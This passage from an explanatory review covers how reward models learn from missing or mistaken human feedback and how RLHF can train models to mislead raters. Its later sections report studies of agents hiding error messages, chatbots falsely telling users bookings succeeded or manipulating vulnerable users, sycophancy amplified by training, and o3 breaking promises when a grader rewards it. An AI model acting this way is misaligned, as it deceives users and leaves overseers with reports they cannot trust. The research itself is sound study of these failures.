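Suppose raters pick the right answer 80% of the time in both cookery and tax law, but the dataset has 900 cookery pairs and only 100 tax pairs. If the model can learn a separate gap for each subject, both estimates will centre on +1.39, with standard errors of about 0.08 for cookery and 0.25 for tax. The shortage of tax pairs makes the tax estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because the chance of a rating depended only on the subject, which the company recorded.

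If the dataset had no tax pairs, nothing in it would determine the tax gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the scores as underdetermined outside the data's coverage. The reward model would still score every tax answer, based on whatever it learned from other subjects, which might be a preference for accurate figures or for a reassuring tone.

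Missing labels can also bias the fit if the model is too simple to match all the preferences. Suppose raters prefer the longer answer 80% of the time in cookery and 30% of the time in tax law, but the model can learn only one effect of length for both subjects. With 900 cookery pairs and 100 tax pairs, the longer answer wins 75% of comparisons, and the model scores it 1.10 higher. With equal numbers of pairs, the longer answer would win 55%, and the model would score it 0.20 higher. Real reward models are far more flexible, but they also share what they learn across subjects and may have a similar bias.

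A more serious bias arises if a rater's choice affects whether the company receives the label. Suppose right answers would win 60% of comparisons, but raters submit 80% of their choices for right answers and only 40% for wrong ones, perhaps because those who spotted an error feel surer. Right answers then win 75% of the submitted comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.10 instead of 0.41. This selection shifts the gap by the log of the ratio of the two submission rates, here log 2 = 0.69. Collecting more data this way doesn't remove the shift, because the verdicts are not missing at random.

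Even a perfect fit to raters' choices determines only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the reward for every answer to a tax question wouldn't change the model's predictions of which answers raters choose. A company therefore can't compare average rewards in tax and cookery to find out which subject its chatbot answers better.

### Weighting the training loss

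The weighting used earlier to estimate error rates can also go into training. If V is 1 when somebody rated a pair and π is the chance that somebody would, the weighted loss is

Σ (V/π) × [−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))]

This approach became established in recommender systems, where people mostly rate films and songs they expected to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) first showed how badly such ratings can distort an evaluation. The study built a complete table of film ratings, revealed about 5% of it, favouring high ratings, and compared two sets of predictions. The first set wrongly gave five stars to many one-star films, and the second did the same for many four-star films. Across the full table, the average error was 0.10 stars for the first set and 0.03 for the second. But the revealed sample contained few one-star ratings, so the unweighted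 errors were 0.01 and 0.17, which made the first set look better. Weighting recovered both true errors almost exactly.

Schnabel and colleagues divided each rating's training loss by the chance of observing that rating. They tested this on two real datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items.

| Dataset | Ratings used for training | Squared error, unweighted | Squared error, weighted |
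|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | Over 300,000, for songs that 15,400 users chose themselves | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 24 from each of 290 people, for coats they had looked at in a mock shop | 1.202 | 1.093 |

For the songs, they estimated the chance of observing a rating using a small sample of random ratings, in effect an audit. For the coats, they relied only on recorded features such as the shopper's age and the type of coat. The error fell by 48% for the songs and 9% for the coats. The random sample may explain part of this difference, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

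If the estimated chances are wrong, each item counts too much or too little. A company that believes raters judge 10% of tax pairs, when they judge only 5%, will give those pairs half the correct weight. In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting with even poor estimates never made the evaluation worse than not weighting at all.

People are the authority on whether they like a song, so the only problem with the song ratings is that some are missing. A rater who approves a tax answer, however, may be wrong. Suppose raters judge 50 of 1,000 tax pairs and pick the right answer in 23 of them. Weighting each judgment by 20 to account for the unrated pairs turns the 23 right picks and 27 wrong ones into 460 and 540, so the right answer still wins 46% of the time and the gap is still −0.16.

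Weighting can even make the reward model worse. Suppose the model learns a single gap between right and wrong answers for all subjects from 950 cookery pairs, in which the right answer wins 94% of the time, and the 50 tax pairs. Without weighting, right answers win 91.6% of comparisons, and the gap is 2.39. If the company weights the two subjects equally, right answers win 70%, and the gap falls to 0.85. The weighting correctly gives tax more influence, but most of the tax labels favour the wrong answer.

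The same can happen within one subject, because selective responses can partly offset the effect of missed errors, as they did in the earlier estimates from user ratings. Suppose tax raters notice 10% of errors, and submit their choice 90% of the time when they notice an error and 30% of the time when they don't. Right answers then win 55% of the submitted comparisons, a gap of +0.20. Weighting by the true submission rates would restore the 46% win rate and the gap of −0.16.

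*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights preference pairs from mixed sources to train a reward model for a chosen target. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how raising the weight of each training pair would change the reward model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. It then converts these estimates into one weight per pair, chosen to reduce the model's reliance on surface cues, and retrains the model. Such weights could reduce the influence of wrongly labeled pairs, which weighting by the checking rate cannot do. But they depend on trusted comparisons that cover the relevant questions, so a benchmark with no difficult tax questions can't be used to identify misleading tax pairs.

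### Correcting for the raters' mistakes

If a company knows how often its raters make each kind of mistake, it can correct the training loss for that. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, do this for verdicts on single answers. Let μ be the chance that a good answer gets a negative verdict, and ν the chance that a bad answer gets a positive one. If "good" means right, μ is one minus specificity and ν is one minus sensitivity. With r = 1 for an approval and r = 0 for a flag, the corrected label is

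(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

This applies the Rogan–Gladen correction from the previous section to one verdict at a time. If the corrected label is c, training uses c times the loss for a right answer plus (1 − c) times the loss for a wrong one. Averaged over the raters' mistakes, this equals the loss that the true labels would give.

The corrected labels can be extreme. These are the values for the invented example with 10,000 answers, using the sensitivities and specificities estimated earlier.

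| | Label for an approval | Label for a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | 1.07 | −0.77 |
| Hard answers | 1.20 | −14.9 |

Raters flagged only 7.5% of the wrong hard answers, so each flag has to offset the credit given to many false approvals. The corrected labels for all 3,000 hard answers average 67%, the estimated share of right answers, but ten more flags would have lowered that average to 61%. The correction also adjusts only the average for a kind of answer and doesn't identify which approvals are false, so the reward model has only the few flags to learn from when telling right answers of that kind from wrong ones.

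The guarantees in Pan and colleagues' paper require the two error rates, μ and ν, to add up to less than one, or equivalently, sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than one. For preference pairs, this is the same boundary as the sign flip. A rater picks the wrong answer with probability 1 − p whichever side that answer is on, so the error rates add up to 2(1 − p), which is below one only if p is above one half. At d = 0.1 the sum is 1.08, so the method's assumptions exclude the case where raters teach the model the wrong order.

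The method needs a small set of clean labels because noisy verdicts alone are generally not enough to determine μ and ν. A small network predicts both rates for each answer from its text. Training adjusts the predictions until the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. The method compares the two sets using optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another with the smallest total distance between matched points.

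Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied between answers. They measured success by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average label.

| Dataset | No correction | Best of 20 other methods | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.19 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
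| UltraFeedback | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

Replacing the individual rates with a single rate for all answers lowered R² on HelpSteer from 0.34 to 0.10, which suggests that simpler corrections may also work less well. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), for example, estimates how often an existing reward model makes each kind of mistake and corrects later training for it, with accuracy gains of up to 6.7 percentage points. A correction that uses the same rates in every subject would be too weak for tax law and too strong for cooking.

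Pan and colleagues' results don't show how the method would handle answers that raters can hardly check. In the experiment where they varied the noise, they flipped at most 20% of labels in each direction, so μ + ν was at most 0.4. For the hard answers in the invented example, the sum is 0.94. The clean labels also have to include hard answers, for the same reason an AI judge's calibration set does.

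### Learning from what users copy

Most users give no explicit verdict, but some copy, like or share an answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model on such actions. It assumes that users copy an answer only if they are both satisfied with it and inclined to act. These two conditions divide users into four groups, and the company can observe only the group that meets both.

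| Group | Satisfied | Inclined to act | Copies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | No |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | No |
| Negative and passive | No | No | No |

Treating every uncopied answer as bad would mislabel the positive and passive group, the good answers that users didn't copy. This group can be much larger for some kinds of prompts than for others. Wang and colleagues note that people often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy anything from a casual conversation.

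ImplicitRM works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. From these, one small network estimates y, the chance that the user is satisfied, and another estimates t, the chance that the user is inclined to act.
2. The method puts every copied answer in the positive and active group. It divides each uncopied answer among the other three groups in proportion to their estimated chances. The positive and passive share is y(1 − t)/(1 − yt).
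3. The first network trains on these shares, counting each uncopied answer as partly satisfactory and partly unsatisfactory. The second network trains on the same shares to predict who is inclined to act.
4. The method recalculates the shares from the new estimates and repeats the process.

For example, if y is 60% and t is 20%, users should copy the answer 12% of the time. When a user doesn't copy it, the method counts the answer as 55% satisfactory, since 0.6 × 0.8/0.88 ≈ 0.55. The reward model is the first network.

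Wang and colleagues simulated copying on the three datasets Pan and colleagues used. Treating uncopied answers as bad gave an R² of 0.12 on HelpSteer, 0.15 on UltraFeedback and 0.55 on PKU-SafeRLHF. ImplicitRM raised these to 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, beating all 14 other methods. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over the simplest method shrank from about 0.65 when users copied 10% of satisfactory answers to about 0.10 when they copied 90%.

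These are large improvements, but copying data have the same identification problem as counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The company observes only the product yt, so a copying rate of 12% fits 60% satisfaction with 20% of users inclined to act, but also 20% satisfaction with 60% inclined to act. The training steps don't resolve this. Once yt matches the observed copying rate, the average target for the first network is

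yt + (1 − yt) × y(1 − t)/(1 − yt) = y

so the next round leaves the estimate where it was, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that Wang and colleagues add for numerical stability. The equations also treat the two networks symmetrically. If they exchanged roles, the fit would be just as good. Which of the many possible solutions training reaches must therefore depend on the starting values, the networks' design and when training stops.

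Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, assuming the estimated group probabilities are correct. To calculate those probabilities, the company would already have to know how satisfied users are with each answer, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

The simulation also left out the hardest part of the problem, because satisfactory answers had the same chance of being copied whether they came from factual questions or casual conversation. Wang and colleagues first made every satisfied user and half of the dissatisfied ones act, then randomly hid or restored positive feedback until it covered a chosen share of the satisfactory answers. The copying rate is then a constant times satisfaction, so a model trained to predict copying would, with enough data, already rank the answers correctly and only score them too low. R² penalises low scores even when the ranking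 is right, so some of ImplicitRM's advantage may come from correcting the overall level. That correction probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because chatbots trained with ImplicitRM's rewards also did better on safety tests.

A more informative simulation would make copying common in some subjects and rare in others. In a real product, the company could measure y directly by asking a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, provided most of them replied. Dividing the copying rate by y would then give t.

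Even a perfect version of ImplicitRM would learn what satisfies users, which can differ from what is true. If a user copies a wrong filing deadline into a calendar, the method counts the copy as a certain positive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that positive feedback may be unreliable, for example because of accidental clicks, and leave this for later work. Accidental clicks are probably scattered fairly evenly, whereas copies of wrong answers would be most common where users can't check. They based their HelpSteer labels on the dataset's helpfulness ratings. Its separate correctness ratings would have allowed a test closer to this question.

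### Correcting an AI judge with human choices

Many companies have an AI judge choose between answers and collect human choices for only a small sample. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the human sample to correct the judge. Its method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the chatbot's probability of writing the answer divided by a fixed earlier version's probability of writing it. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry loss, so missed errors can reverse these scores too.

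Their debiased version, DDPO, calculates

loss on the AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the human-labelled pairs with the judge's choices − loss on the same pairs with the human choices)

The part in brackets estimates how much the judge's mistakes distort the loss. The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, which uses it for estimation rather than training. If different models wrote the answers in the two sets, DDPO also weights the human-labelled pairs to resemble the AI-labelled ones. The weighting works only if every relevant kind of answer has some chance of appearing in the human-labelled set.

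A second method, DIPO, does not use the Bradley–Terry model. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the new chatbot's answers to the old one's, using the human choices to correct the judge's estimate. In large samples, its error depends on the product of the error in the judge's preferences and the error in the estimated probability of each answer being written. The estimate can therefore be accurate if either the judge's preferences or those probabilities are accurate.

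A judge that usually agrees with humans reduces the number of human labels needed. In the error bound for DDPO, the term for the human sample is proportional to the square root of the rate at which the judge and humans disagree. A disagreement rate of 10% therefore reduces this term as much as collecting ten times as many human labels would.

In three experiments, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the preference labels to imitate a poor judge, then restored the true labels for 20% of the pairs. In a fourth, a weak language model supplied the judge's labels and a stronger one stood in for the humans. The table shows how often an evaluator preferred the trained model's answers to those in a comparison set. The summary and dialogue figures are for answers generated at the lower of two randomness settings. The comparison sets differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within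 a row.

| Task and source of wrong labels | DPO on all labels mixed | DDPO | DPO on true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, weak AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed 77–92% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on true labels when the flips were random, but only 60% when the errors came from a real model. Random flips are easier to correct because they are equally common in every kind of pair. At a 40% flip rate, the better answer also still wins most comparisons, so the order is never reversed. DIPO generally closed less than half of the corresponding gap. The main comparisons for DDPO leave out a model trained only on the 20% of pairs with true labels, so they don't show how much the judge's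 labels added.

Both methods treat human choices as correct. Suppose the AI judge picks the right answer in 90% of difficult tax pairs, while human raters, who notice 10% of the errors, pick it in 46%. DDPO will treat the 44-point difference as the judge's bias and remove it. The learned gap will fall from +2.20 to −0.16, so training will favor the wrong answer even though the judge was mostly right. Because the theory defines the target as human preference, this counts as a successful correction and the reversal goes undetected.

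The same formula could help the company if the small set came from a better reference standard. Specialists with enough time and the right sources could label a random sample of pairs, including difficult tax pairs, and the correction would shift the judge towards their verdicts. It would still correct the average bias across the pairs it covers, so the correction for tax pairs would be imprecise if the sample contained very few of them.

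## What training on such a reward does to the model's answers

Developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy on its scores, but the policy's answers keep changing, and the share of errors that people notice can change with them. Suppose 20 of every 100 chatbot answers are wrong, and users flag half of the errors and never flag a right answer. If training then cuts the flags from 10 to 5, the chatbot may be making half as many errors, or it may be making just as many while users flag only a quarter of them.

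| | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of errors flagged | Flags | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| After training, fewer errors | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| After training, errors harder to notice | 20 | 25% | 5 | 15 |

Both new versions look equally good to the company, even if it corrects for the 50% sensitivity it measured before training. A reward for avoiding flags doesn't favour making fewer errors over making errors more convincing. Where the policy can work out the right answer, making fewer errors may be easier. Where it can't, training may only be able to make the errors more convincing. If raters missed so many errors that the reward model scores wrong answers above right ones, training will make errors more common.

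### A rater who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees only part of what an AI agent did, through observations such as a log file. The rater uses these observations to form beliefs about what happened, then compares results by their expected value under those beliefs. Standard RLHF treats the comparisons as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it therefore finds the policy whose results look best to the rater.

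Let J be the true average value of a policy's results and J_obs their average value as the rater sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, which means that it gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Lang and colleagues proved that if RLHF chooses a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is actually worse, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation, because a higher J_obs with a lower J requires a larger E⁺ − E⁻, and so a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce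 the same log. "Deceptive" refers to the effect on the rater's beliefs, so the agent need not intend to deceive.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that depends on them. The agent gets 1 point for installing the drivers and another 10 for installing CUDA, but loses 5 if it tries to install CUDA and fails. It can also add a command that hides error messages. The rater dislikes hidden failures, which lose the agent 1 point more than visible ones.

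If the log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Suppose the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely.

| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers and CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error visible | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
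| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |
| Agent stopped after the drivers | One success | 1 | −2 |

If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that leaves errors visible earns 3.5 points on average, and the rater sees 3.5. An agent that hides errors earns 3 on average, but the rater sees 4.5. Because RLHF rewards what the rater sees, it will train the agent to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

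More generally, let h be the probability that the rater gives to a hidden failure, and r the extra cost of hiding it. To the rater, a log with only the drivers is worth 1 − h(5 + r). Hiding a failure looks better than showing it if this is more than −4, or

h < 5 / (5 + r)

When r = 1, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors unless the rater is more than 83% sure of a hidden failure. In simulations with an artificial rater, the agent's behaviour switched at exactly the threshold the formula predicts.

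But a suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and earn 1 point. A rater who is 90% sure that a log showing only the drivers conceals a failure will value it at −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors visible averages −2.5, so RLHF teaches the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the rater can see that it hid nothing.

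In another example, the agent can install a second package whose installer writes to the log only when it fails. If the rater is 90% confident that no log entry means success, RLHF teaches the agent to skip the installation. The rater makes much the same mistake as a company that counts a missing verdict as approval.

### What remains unknown when the rater's view is known

One possible remedy is to give the learning algorithm an accurate model of what the rater saw and believed. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF had chosen the wrong policy. The algorithm found the best policy in three of them, but in the case described in the table above, the agent still learned to hide errors.

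A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely and values each at 11. The rater would make the same choices if a success with error messages on were worth 1 and a success with them off were worth 21, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish the two pairs of values. An algorithm that settled on the second pair would teach the agent to turn off error messages, even though it had modelled the rater perfectly.

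Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*, and it varies from task to task. In the silent installer example, the comparisons are enough to recover the true values, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. They also proved that without ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. But some ambiguity remained in one of the three successful cases, and they attribute the correct result there to luck.

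The remedy is also hard to apply outside a simulation. A company would have to know what each rater believed about everything missing from the log, which differs from person to person. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would judge it correctly on average, even from a partial log. But training changes the agent's behavior, so the rater's knowledge would soon be out of date.

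### An experiment with human evaluators

The theorem describes unlimited training with a simplified rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes errors harder for real people to notice. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, a model reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program to solve a problem, and the program counts as correct if it passes all the dataset's tests for that problem.

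The researchers trained models on three rewards, two for QuALITY and one for programming. For QuALITY, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for that task, and a more general one was trained on users' votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

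Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering to judge the QuALITY answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, could consult the passage or run the code, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

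| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Incorrect verdicts on all outputs, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Incorrect verdicts on all outputs, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

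Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, the sensitivity of the evaluators' feedback fell from 59% to 35%, and they made more mistakes than they would have by guessing at random. Wen and colleagues calculated the false approvals only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

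Lower effort doesn't explain it either. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540). The outputs had changed. On QuALITY, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. On one programming problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests and the trained model's only 26.8%. The original program's clear structure made its error easy to find. The trained model's program had convoluted nested loops, so the evaluators relied on their own tests, all of which it passed.

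Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. In these models, correctness rose and false approvals increased much less. This suggests that most of the effect came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Stories that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found two problems with the QuALITY experiments. First, the code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that they did not in about 86–88% of cases. Second, the reward models scored arguments about a story without being given any of its text.

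The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have recognised it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward, the policy learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the full story to both models, which required replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

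To isolate the effect of the missing text, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text was essential to the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared even without the full text. This contradicts their claim that the pattern was due entirely to the missing text. The newer model or the new prompts must have contributed to its disappearance.

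They also didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the remaining errors became harder to notice. Accuracy can rise even as people approve a larger share of the wrong answers. In the original experiment with this reward, people approved 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. At those rates, false approvals here would have fallen only from 24 to 20 per 100 answers, although the number of errors almost halved.

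The critique is weaker for the other two experiments. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward, although its reward model also lacked the story. In the programming experiment, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues didn't test how much it mattered. That experiment, in which evaluators' false approvals rose by 18 points, remains the better evidence that RLHF can make errors harder to notice.

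A version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025 includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also argued that shortening inputs is common outside the largest AI companies, and that they never prompted or directly rewarded a model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither the shortened stories nor the missing text, and presents the setup as ordinary practice.

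The reply is reasonable about the missing story but less convincing about the shortened ones. Raters often judge answers without the sources they need, and a reward model trained on their choices will have the same limitation. But cutting the stories made it impossible for the policy to answer correctly in most cases, so all it could do was try to sound convincing. The results are best read as showing what RLHF does when neither the policy nor the reward model has the necessary information. A tax chatbot could be in that position if a user asks about a recent rule that neither model has seen. The rerun suggests that training can improve accuracy considerably when both models have the source.

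Chandna and colleagues doubt that this experiment shows how strongly ordinary RLHF encourages models to mislead people, though they don't dispute that training on human feedback can create that incentive. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which Fluri also worked on, argues more broadly that many studies of misaligned AI behaviour need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

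### How training enlarges a small bias

Sycophancy gives a simpler picture of how training can multiply a rater's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and the chatbot can either agree or correct it. RLHF usually rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving too far from its starting point. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original policy gives answer y, and r(y) is the answer's score, the ideal result of this training is a new policy

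π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

where β is the strength of the training and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The share of answers that agree with the false belief then changes by

Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where A is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and the covariance is calculated over the original policy's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive. If training is weak, the condition is simply that agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections.

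For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores it 0.41 higher, and each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5.

| Training strength (β) | Agreement, if it starts at 50% | Agreement, if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 88% | 7% |
| 10 | 98% | 37% |

A fairly mild preference among raters can therefore produce a chatbot that nearly always agrees. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect is small if the original policy almost always gives the same kind of answer, because training then has little variation to act on. A policy confident of the facts should be less affected, although the right-hand column shows that strong training can still change it a lot. If the policy is unsure about the same subjects as its raters, the effect will be largest where people are least able to check the answers.

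Average scores can also be misleading when training is strong. Suppose half of the original answers are corrections that score 1. The other half agree with the user, and of these, 90% score 0 and 10% are especially charming and score 3. Corrections have the higher average, 1 compared with 0.3. Now suppose the company generates several answers to each prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one, a method known as best-of-N.

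| Answers generated per prompt | Chance that the chosen answer agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 23% |
| 16 | 56% |
| 64 | 96% |

The method usually finds a correction among four answers, but among 64, at least one is almost certain to be both charming and wrong. A company that tested the method with only four answers would conclude that it reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal can occur as β increases during training.

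These results describe an idealised policy, which real training only approximates. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and that this changed behaviour in every setup they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. But the penalty is meant for agreement with false beliefs, so somebody has to identify which beliefs are false, which is difficult in the same subjects where raters miss errors.

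### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied what might happen if a company trained a chatbot directly on users' ratings. (Carroll is also one of the critics of Wen and colleagues' experiment.) They had a small Llama model talk to simulated users, played mostly by another copy of the same model, which also produced the ratings. In each round, they trained the chatbot to imitate its best-rated conversations and avoid its worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations from the updated model.

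One of their four settings closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example. A user asks the chatbot to book a restaurant or a flight, but the booking system returns an error that the user can't see. After training, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded, in one case even though the error message included an instruction not to give false information. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, for example by criticising the weather at the destination. A user who believes the booking succeeded gives a good rating and discovers the error only after the rating is in the training data.

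In other settings, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or endorse political violence when the simulated user would reward this. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful answers, it learned to recognise those users from the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. A random audit of 300 conversations would include only about six with such users, so the overall error rate could look low even if the chatbot treated them very badly.

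Adding ordinary safety training to each round barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data helped more, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judge missed. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

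The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen with real users. Williams and colleagues designed the settings to include users who reward bad answers, and acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent typical people in every setting. The booking example requires the weakest assumption about users, since almost anyone would be pleased to hear a booking had succeeded.

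### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a released product is ChatGPT's sycophantic GPT-4o update, described in the first section. OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including correctness and safety, and believes the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

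Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other tests looked good. It followed the favourable ratings from a user trial rather than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The trial was poorly suited to finding this problem, because if training has taught a model to please users, a trial that measures how pleased they are will show the fault as an improvement. The testers judged the model differently, so they could notice a problem that the ratings didn't show. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and will consider delaying a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials go well.

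The episode is limited evidence about verification bias. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal is unknown. The company's account also gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the updated model made more factual mistakes or whether users noticed a smaller share of them. The episode does show that a reward based partly on user approval can contribute to a serious fault in a product, and that user approval may rise without revealing the fault.

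### Learning what the grader wants

A model might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which is a more general strategy than agreeing with users or writing confidently. The grader could be a reward model, a program or a person. As long as the grader can recognise good answers, this strategy produces good answers, so developers can't tell it apart from the behaviour they intended by looking at the scores. The two differ when the grader can't check an answer, because the strategy then produces whatever looks right.

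*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a way to measure whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If the model's behaviour follows the grader's preference in both cases, it is *reward-seeking* on that task.

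In one test, the model had promised a supervisor something and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken, if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken, if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

To test whether later versions of the model simply absorb any document more thoroughly, Højmark and colleagues also wrote documents that set two other parties against each other, with no grader involved, and measured the effect on coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow during training, while that of the other parties changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised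 the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

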